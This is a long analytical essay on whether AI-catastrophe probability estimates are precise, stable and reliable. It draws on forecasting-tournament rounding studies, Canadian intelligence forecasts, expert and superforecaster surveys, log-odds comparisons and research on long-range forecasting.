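The −0.5% in the first row means that coarsening, such as moving every forecast between 0 and 14% to about 7%, slightly improved accuracy on the median question for forecasters as a whole. The likely reason is overconfidence, as when a forecaster says 2% for events that happen 8% of the time.

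The improvement is larger under a logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened and so penalizes confident mistakes severely. Under this rule, coarsening improved the lowest forecasts by a median of 7.5% and a mean of 1.1%. Superforecasters still lost accuracy, by a median of 55%.

The median LEAP expert's 0.3%, 2% and 5% all fall in this lowest band, as does the 10% at the bottom of Geoffrey Hinton's range. Lina Khan's 15% is just inside the next band, where coarsening reduced the accuracy of forecasters as a whole by about 4%. Whether AI figures behave like these forecasts is a separate question, but if they did, the precision of the low ones would be justified only if they came from unusually good forecasters.

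Jeffrey Friedman described the earlier results more hopefully to the Early Warning Project, saying that forecasters generally gained the most from precision when probabilities were very small, and could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. The published results support the first claim for superforecasters, but not for forecasters in general. They don't test the second directly, because 2% and 5% fall in the same band.

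In the 2015 version, replacing forecasts between 5% and 20% with the midpoint of Directive 203's "very unlikely" improved average scores by about 20% for forecasters as a whole and 8% for superforecasters. This result calls for caution, because other results for low forecasts changed greatly before publication. For example, the average loss in the lowest of the seven equal bands fell from 31.9% to 3.4%. Still, it is another reason not to assume that every digit in a low forecast is worth keeping.

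The test is also a poor guide to differences below 1%. A person who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% has an expected Brier score only 0.00008 worse than someone who says 0.1%. A logarithmic rule is more sensitive to such errors, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% when the event happens. To avoid this, Friedman and colleagues changed every 0% to 1% before applying the rule.

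### Simulated phrases and short deadlines

Everyone in the tournament gave numbers. The researchers then calculated how much information would have been lost if a writer had turned each number into a phrase and a reader had turned the phrase back into the midpoint of its range. Mandel and Irwin's experiment with "likely" and "unlikely" showed that real readers often do worse than this, so words could lose more information than the calculation suggests.

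Real writers may do better than the tournament test suggests. In the 2017 experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, percentages were less accurate than phrases. The two studies are compatible because the tournament test measures the effect of discarding detail from a number someone has already chosen, while the experiment tests whether people choose numbers less accurately than words. The tournament participants also had more practice, and many had training.

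The choice of midpoints accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. Forecasts in the lowest band tend to cluster near zero, so a reader who knew this would interpret "remote" as less than the 7% midpoint. When the researchers replaced midpoints with the average forecast in each band, most groups lost less accuracy, but they still lost some.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. All the questions were about future events, whereas intelligence analysts also judge present facts, such as whether a terrorist is hiding in a certain house. The researchers expect judging the present to be easier, but had no data to confirm it. The participants were also volunteers, not a representative sample of foreign policy analysts.

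On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. In the 2015 version, precision improved accuracy less for "long-term" forecasts, meaning those made at least 83 days ahead. The superforecasters' mean loss from rounding to seven equal bands was 10.3% on these forecasts, compared with 37.7% overall. For forecasters as a whole it was 1.2%, which could have been due to chance. Rounding to three bands still produced a loss of 6.2% for the whole group, and rounding to two bands 17.4%, so even the longer-range forecasts contained more information than "we assess" can express. But LEAP's nearest deadline was years away, not months.

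### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Working analysts face pressures that volunteers don't, and few agencies keep the records needed to score them. Canada is an exception because Alan Barnes had the analysts in one unit attach numbers to phrases such as "very unlikely." *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 of the unit's analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa. In one forecast, with details removed, an analyst judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

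The analysts could choose from only nine values: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%. Outside experts later judged what had happened. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew how often the predicted events happened overall, and gave that percentage every time, would have scored 0.240. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research.

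The analysts were underconfident, so their forecasts should have been closer to 0 or 100%. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this afterwards by changing 25% to 10% and 75% to 90%, for example. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Allowing the corrected forecasts to take any value, rather than only the original nine, reduced the gap only slightly more, to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

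Some forecasts could not be scored. About 16% had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of those with numbers had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The average score worsened to 0.097 when they treated every forecast without a number as 50%, and to 0.090 when they gave partial credit for unclear outcomes, but both scores are still good.

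In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the Canadian analysts were as exceptional as the comparison with Tetlock's experts implied. Those experts had often forecast five or more years ahead, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. The experts had also answered anonymously, whereas the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers. Over similar periods, the best teams in the Good Judgment Project had scored about as well as the Canadians.

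The questions may also have been easy. More than half the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were almost certain and right. Mandel and Barnes had argued that easy questions didn't explain the underconfidence, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. But the experts rated the difficulty afterwards, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what "harder" was being compared with. Their example was a question about a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. If no clash happens by the deadline, the question looks easy, even if one nervous junior officer could have started a war.

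They also raised a problem with their own tournament. The Brier score penalizes missing a disaster and raising a false alarm equally, although the consequences may be very different. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a world war that then happens gets a penalty of 0.98 on that question. Across 1,000 questions, this adds only about 0.001 to their average, so they could have an excellent record despite being wrong about the event that mattered most.

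A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, gave some support to the Canadian analysts. It covered 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used phrases that the researchers could translate into numbers. Those 2,013 were also well calibrated and somewhat underconfident, and the researchers found no sign that easy topics were the main reason. For instance, the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the other forecasts.

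The follow-up also makes the Canadian record weaker evidence for the value of using numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and reported high accuracy whether or not the analysts had assigned numeric probabilities. The analysts evidently knew a good deal about how likely events were, but they don't seem to have needed numbers to know it, and nine values were enough to record what they knew.

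## How stable the AI figures are and how far apart they lie

Researchers can check whether someone gives the same probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 when asked again or in different words, though nobody can yet score these forecasts as outside experts scored the Canadian analysts'. If someone says 15% on Monday and 5% on Thursday without learning anything in between, the figure can't be exact to the nearest percentage point. The same is true if they give 15% for one wording of a question and 1% for another.

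Differences between people's estimates get more attention than changes in one person's estimate, and for AI they are very large. But they are little help in judging how many digits are justified in any one person's figure, because two people can disagree while each keeps a stable estimate.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. The participants argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The long-range forecasts couldn't be scored against outcomes in time, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

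Hadshar and the institute reported the AI results. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. Catastrophe had nearly the same definition as in the 2026 LEAP survey, whose expert medians are in the last row.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
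| AI catastrophe, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030 it was 200 times as high, although both groups thought extinction that soon very unlikely.

People within each group disagreed even more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters gave probabilities from about 0.0001% to 37% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between 0.1% and near certainty. AI experts' answers on extinction within the next few years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as titotal notes.

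Part of the reason is that a small probability has no obvious lower limit above zero. titotal compares the question with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows nothing about the country can still rule out 20 billion people, and probably anything below 10,000, which limits how wrong even a bad guess can be. No similar limit stops a forecaster from answering one in a million or one in a trillion. Large ratios between estimates can also make a disagreement look more important than it is. Two forecasters who say 0.0001% and 0.00000001% differ by a factor of 10,000, but both are practically certain that humanity will survive.

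After four months of argument, participants disagreed about AI extinction nearly as much as they had at the start. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together, according to Morris (2023) in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

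### Who is on the panel

The LEAP experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the figure the tournament's AI experts gave four years earlier, despite rapid AI progress in between. The figure probably fell because the two groups were mostly different people, not because experts became less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

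Like LEAP's forecasts for 2050, the answers for 2100 depend on how fast a question assumes AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These answers are about different futures, so the gap between them isn't a sign of instability. But an expert who changes their mind about the speed of progress has good reason to change their figure too.

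Groups with a special interest in the subject give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher median, in the 40% to 60% band, for the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk before it began. Their question came from a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher had answered 5%. However, the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and their version of the question was worded slightly differently and offered bands instead of a blank to fill in.

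Even one set of answers can yield several headline numbers. The researchers' median in 2023 was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. An advocate could quote either. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, considers four kinds of average and leaves forecasts of zero out of all of them. Two of the four require this, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

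### Two questions for AI researchers

The 2023 survey was one of a series by AI Impacts, a research project that questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists three versions of the survey's extinction question, and each participant saw one. The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The second asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The third added a 100-year limit to the first.

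In the 2022 survey, the median was 5% for the first version and 10% for the second. Nobody could consistently give both answers, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. But different researchers answered the two versions, and most people choose round numbers. If about half of each sample answered 5% or below, a few extra people with higher estimates in one sample would be enough to move its median from 5% to 10%. So the doubling may be due partly to the wording and partly to chance in who saw which question.

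In the same survey, respondents also divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction given as an example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%. This format is awkward for anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. Someone who puts its chance at one in a million has to enter 0.0001% for the worst outcome and something like 49.9999% for another, and may well round the small number up to 1% or down to 0%.

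After the tournament, its organisers put two similar conditions to the same people. Hadshar reports that 23 AI experts gave a median of 6% for extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply) arrives by 2070. Their median was 3% if "transformative AI" arrives by then. The organisers defined its arrival as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 15%. The difference may be justified, since less powerful AI could produce an economic boom. The superforecasters gave 1% under both conditions.

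### Percentages and odds

Changing how people stated their answers had the largest effect. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the organisers first showed examples of probabilities written as odds: a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000, and 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance".

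| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The AI figure fell by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes this to anchoring, people's tendency when unsure to give estimates close to a number they have just seen or had in mind. The references to lightning and presidents suggest tiny chances, while asking for percentages may push estimates up, because the percentages people see in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100. At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

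The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. A cleaner experiment would give some people the rare events as percentages and others only common events as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

The experiment also did not include experts or superforecasters. Most experts already had a view, and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities, so their estimates would probably shift less than the public's. But even a much smaller shift than the public's could be large. For example, a thousandfold drop would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.003%.

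Morris describes a related problem with very small probabilities. People usually treat them as zero, but they tend to give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it, so asking people for a probability may change the one they give.

Two surveys can disagree even when both ask for percentages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had found that the median American put AI extinction by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The tournament's college graduates said 2%. These two results, both from the American public, are about as far apart as Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15% and the LEAP experts' figure of 2% for catastrophe by 2050.

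### The same people, asked again

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were concerned experts and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned expert for 31. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

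The concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, according to Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives final medians of 20% and 0.12%.

These small changes count against the idea that people make up a new number every time someone asks. But the participants knew what they had said before and which side they were on, so they may have been remembering an answer as much as judging the question afresh. The changes may also have come from good arguments, which wouldn't mean the figures were unstable.

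LEAP has a larger set of repeated answers, though to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about how important AI will be by 2040, rated on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Participants assigned probabilities to the levels in summer 2025 and again about nine months later.

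Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose by only 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. But about 15% of people went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. These changes partly cancelled out, so the averages look more stable than the individual answers. The same could be true of the two medians in the 2023 collaboration, where each group had only eleven members.

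Nine months of AI news also separated the two rounds, and some people surely had good reasons to change their estimates. To measure instability alone, researchers would have to ask again after people had forgotten their first answer but before they had learned much. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that could be adapted for this. Participants completed the same two forms in the first and last of five surveys, with the response formats reversed.

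### 15%, 17% and 2% in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure for comparing these shifts. Moves from 1% to 3% and from 50% to 52% are both two points, but the first triples the probability and the second hardly changes it. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so the same evidence moves everyone by the same distance on the log-odds scale.

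The odds for 15% are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, and for 2% they are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. The log-odds are −1.73 and −3.89, a gap of 2.16. Moving from 2% to 15% would take evidence about 8.6 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 15% to 17%, a log-odds gap of 0.15, would take evidence only 1.16 times as likely.

| Comparison | Figures | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
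| Two nearby figures | 15% and 17% | 0.15 |
| Sceptics before and after eight weeks | 0.1% and 0.12% | 0.18 |
| Concerned experts before and after eight weeks | 25% and 20% | 0.29 |
| AI researchers, two wordings | 5% and 10% | 0.75 |
| Superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | 0.38% and 3% | 2.09 |
| Two distant figures | 15% and 2% | 2.16 |
| The public, percentages and odds | 2% and 1 in 30 million | 13.3 |

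The gap between 15% and 17% is smaller than every shift in the table, including those of people who had spent weeks on the question. A shift of 0.29 would turn 15% into 12% or 19%, depending on its direction. The gap between 15% and 2% is much more robust. Even a shift as large as the one between the researchers' two wordings would keep the 15% figure between 8% and 27% and the 2% figure between 1% and 4%, and those ranges don't overlap.

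This fits what most people would guess, that a p(doom) can separate a serious worry from a slight one but isn't precise enough to justify a second digit. It holds only as long as everyone answers in percentages. If experts reacted to the odds format even a quarter as strongly as the public did, their answers would move by 3.3 on this scale, and the difference between 15% and 2% would be well within the error.

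### Eleven claims and 2.76%

A figure built from smaller estimates can be less stable than any of them. Liam Robins, the blogger who calculated a p(doom) of 17.42% in August 2026, had made a similar calculation in June 2025. He put probabilities on the same eleven claims, such as a 15% chance that human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 and a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness. Together they gave a 30.63% chance of doom.

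He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters mostly thought humanity would be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials were carrying on as if the risk were small. The result was 0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276, or 2.76%.

In the table, the probabilities of two of the claims change by ten percentage points and each of the three multipliers changes by 0.1. If doom requires both claims to be false, as assumed here, the result is proportional to the probability that each is false.

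| Input | Robins's value | Changed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 25% or 5% | 2.4% or 3.1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 40% or 20% | 2.4% or 3.2% |
| Failed predictions of doom | 0.75 | 0.65 or 0.85 | 2.4% or 3.1% |
| Superforecasters' views | 0.2 | 0.1 or 0.3 | 1.4% or 4.1% |
| Developers' and officials' behaviour | 0.6 | 0.5 or 0.7 | 2.3% or 3.2% |
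| All five | – | all lower the result or all raise it | 0.75% or 7.0% |

The five inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and combining them in the usual way (the square root of the sum of their squares, on a logarithmic scale) gives a range of about 1.3% to 4.5%. This still leaves nine of the claims unchanged. titotal makes the general point that multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to produce results spread over several orders of magnitude.

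The calculation also mistakenly multiplies the probability by the three likelihood ratios, which should multiply the odds. Someone who was certain of doom before considering the three reasons would end up at 9% by Robins's method, since 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.09. Applying the ratios to the odds gives 3.8% instead of 2.76%. Robins later gave his 2025 figure as 3.38%, so he seems to have revised it.

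Robins's estimate rose from 2.76% in 2025 to 17.42% in 2026, a change of 2.0 in log-odds, or nearly the distance from 2% to 15%. Before he allowed for other people's opinions, his answers to the eleven claims raised the chance of doom only from 30.63% to 42.22%, a change of 0.5. Most of the rest of the rise came from a new way of making that allowance. In 2026 he replaced his multipliers with a weighted average of his own figure and the superforecasters' 0.88%. The new method would have given about 12.8% in 2025, and the old multipliers would have given 3.8% in 2026.

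Robins wrote in 2025 that he wasn't confident in the answer, and that before starting he had believed p(doom) was somewhere between 1% and 5%. The calculation was useful for showing readers where they disagreed with him, but "1% to 5%" expressed his belief at least as well as 2.76%.

### Disagreement between people

Two people with different evidence, or different views of how the world works, can each have a definite and well-considered credence. So the spread between people doesn't prove that all the figures are meaningless, even when one AI expert says 99% and another says practically zero. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups ended more than 5 apart in log-odds, while neither had moved by more than 0.3. The groups disagreed about how the future will go, and careless answers can't explain the gap.

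Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned at 88%. They were also fairly close, at 30% and 40% respectively, on the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including a halving of the world's population. Karger inferred that much of the disagreement about this century is over timing. People picking numbers at random would be unlikely to agree so closely on these questions and disagree so much about catastrophe by 2100.

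Some of the difference may reflect what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. People may become worried because they learn the arguments, or those who are already worried may be the ones who seek the arguments out.

None of this helps a reader decide whom to believe. If the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 is 3% given everything now known, then 0.38% is a serious underestimate, but it's just as possible that 0.38% is right and 3% is far too high. An outsider with no reason to prefer the experts or the superforecasters should be less sure than either group. A forecaster who learns that equally careful people gave very different numbers has some reason to doubt their own, however steadily they hold it. The spread is therefore good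 evidence that many of the figures are inaccurate, but it doesn't show which ones, or that the forecasters would have done better to keep them vague.

Karger defends collecting the figures on the grounds that they make disagreement visible. He says people in policy debates rarely state the level of risk they are starting from. With a common set of numbers, someone can say that they are much less worried than the experts and explain what they think the experts have missed.

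Agreement wouldn't prove much either. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human researchers. But language models learn from much the same writing, so their answers are not independent. titotal has a similar worry about people. If a prominent thinker says 5% and others start from that number, 5% becomes the moderate view, but the moderate view would have been 0.1% if the thinker had said that instead.

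## What the forecasting evidence shows about a question that never resolves

In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, rounding people's forecasts of world events usually made them less accurate. Defenders of numeric AI probabilities argue from this result that if careful people can tell a 60% chance of a missile test from a 70% chance, they can also tell a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 15% chance.

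Friedman and colleagues wrote that their data can't describe how precision relates to accuracy when the answer is years away. But part of their analysis does support using numeric probabilities for AI catastrophe. They sorted the tournament's questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, and neither grouping did much to predict how finely people could divide the probability scale. The ability wasn't confined to particular subjects, such as Russian elections. A critic who thinks it doesn't extend to AI should be able to name a relevant difference between AI and the subjects tested.

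### What the tournament had

There are several candidates.

| | Tournament | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable questions with known answers | 380 | none |
| Average wait for an answer | 76 days | years or decades |
| Feedback to forecasters | within months | none on catastrophe, some on AI progress |
| Past cases | elections, wars, missile tests | loose analogies |
| Evidence of skill | earlier questions of the same kind | questions on other subjects |

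The Cosmos Institute similarly says that superforecasters develop their calibration on questions with short horizons and a history of similar events, and that they can correct course when they go wrong. It concludes that a superb record on elections is no evidence that the same person's number for an unprecedented event is reliable. That is too strong, because some forecasting skill is general. The hour of training in the tournament improved people's scores, and the lessons it taught aren't specific to foreign policy. But general good habits are a much weaker reason to trust a number than a record on the same kind of question.

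Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, shares part of this worry. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which he wrote with Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov, describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for distant ones.

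Making a stand-in question precise enough to resolve can change its meaning, as happened with one on the forecasting site Metaculus. More than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the fine print defined parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was so far from what people mean by parity that the forecast had little bearing on policy.

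The best check on whether skill carries over is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the same people answered short-range questions and estimated the probability of extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, whose scores would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. As individuals, however, superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

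The superforecasters did worst on the AI questions. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%. They gave only 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, in July 2025. Expecting slow progress is a reason to give catastrophe a low probability, so these misses count somewhat against the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The same general advance in AI caused all four misses, so they are not independent evidence. A forecaster could also be wrong about benchmark results and still be right that humanity will keep control.

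The institute found that the correlations between people's short-range accuracy and their figures for various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A clear correlation would have given readers some reason to side with the more accurate forecasters. A weak relation could easily go undetected in a sample of 38 questions spread over climate, weapons and AI, and more questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%.

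### Forecasts up to a century ahead

The other large difference is time. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few included a stated level of confidence. One forecast, made in 1980, was that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so we can measure the error, but without a probability or a margin we can't tell whether the forecaster was overconfident. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of the review, quotes a cautious guess that superforecasters' accuracy might decline "fairly slowly" over longer periods.

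By then, Tetlock had been waiting decades for the results of a better test. He questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists, and the last of their 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Each group estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes.

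The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score a forecaster would have received by giving every event the same probability, equal to the proportion of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
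| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores got worse with time, but partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes it harder to score well. A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), uses a measure that avoids this problem. It is roughly the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The nuclear experts went from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the other forecasters from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

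So human judgement can be informative about events 25 years ahead. How much this supports numeric probabilities of AI catastrophe depends on why the nuclear questions were easier. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the study, proposed that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. Building a bomb takes a known series of steps, and a specialist can see which states have the means and the motive. Borders change for many local reasons, and expertise gave no advantage in forecasting them. AI catastrophe looks more like the border questions, since people don't agree on how it would come about.

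Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they made the forecasting task easier. They chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". All the nuclear events came from just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. When the team extended its curves beyond the data, it projected that just after the 50-year mark, forecasts of border changes would become no better than always saying 50%. That is a low standard for events that usually don't happen, and 2100 is 74 years away.

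The study also can't support fine distinctions on any subject. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero any chance they thought was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The median LEAP expert's 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 would have been rounded to zero, as would 1% and 4%.

Combining forecasts helped Tetlock's groups most on 25-year forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals typically were. These results are a reason to prefer LEAP's median to one expert's number. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that most people who forecast AI risk may make the same errors.

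In 1997 Tetlock also asked about an event much closer in kind to an AI catastrophe, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Nuclear weapon used by | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

No one used such a weapon by 2022, so the experts had the better Brier score for the first two deadlines, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the other forecasters would have had the better score, 0.73 against the experts' 0.85. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we'll never know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, 25 years without an attack wouldn't have taken remarkable luck, since the chance would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

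The two groups gave nearly the same figures for the deadlines still to come, so knowing which group did better up to 2022 doesn't help anyone choose a number for 2097. In the 2022 tournament, the long-range figures differed widely but were unrelated to forecasters' accuracy, so accuracy doesn't help anyone choose among those figures either.

### What "never resolves" means

Critics' frequent claim that a forecast of human extinction can never resolve is true of some AI forecasts but only partly true of others.

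| Question | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction, no deadline | nobody can score it | stays open |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | nobody can score it | resolves in 2100, favouring 2% over 15% by 1.15 to 1 |
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | survivors can score it, favouring 15% over 2% by 7.5 to 1 | resolves in 2100, favouring 2% over 15% by 1.15 to 1 |

A forecaster who gives a 2% chance of extinction by 2100 gives survival a 98% chance, and one who says 15% gives it 85%. By Bayes' rule, survival would therefore favour the lower figure by 0.98 to 0.85, or 1.15 to 1. After waiting 74 years, someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible would give the lower one a 54% chance of being right and the higher one 46%. Checking every year wouldn't help, because the yearly ratios multiply to the same 1.15. It would take 21 independent outcomes of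 this kind to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

A catastrophe that left survivors would be much better evidence, since it would bring the same person's confidence in the higher figure to 88%.

The Brier score also stops rewarding honesty on extinction questions. If *p* is the true chance of an event and *q* the stated one, a forecaster normally risks a penalty of *q*² when the event doesn't happen and (1 − *q*)² when it does. After extinction, nobody would be left to impose the second penalty. The expected penalty becomes (1 − *p*)*q*², so forecasters in a tournament scored only on human survival would do best by putting the risk at zero, whatever they believed.

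Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the incentive runs the other way, towards higher forecasts. The logarithmic rule penalizes a mistaken zero so severely that, in their view, an unsure forecaster does best to choose a number towards the top of their range. That reasoning could apply to LEAP's catastrophe question but not to extinction, because no one would be alive to apply the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people respond to scoring incentives on questions that won't resolve for decades.

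### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor present a calculation that seems to rule out using a forecaster's record on rare events other than extinction to show that the forecaster exaggerates small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, facing events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor find that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that overestimating such small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

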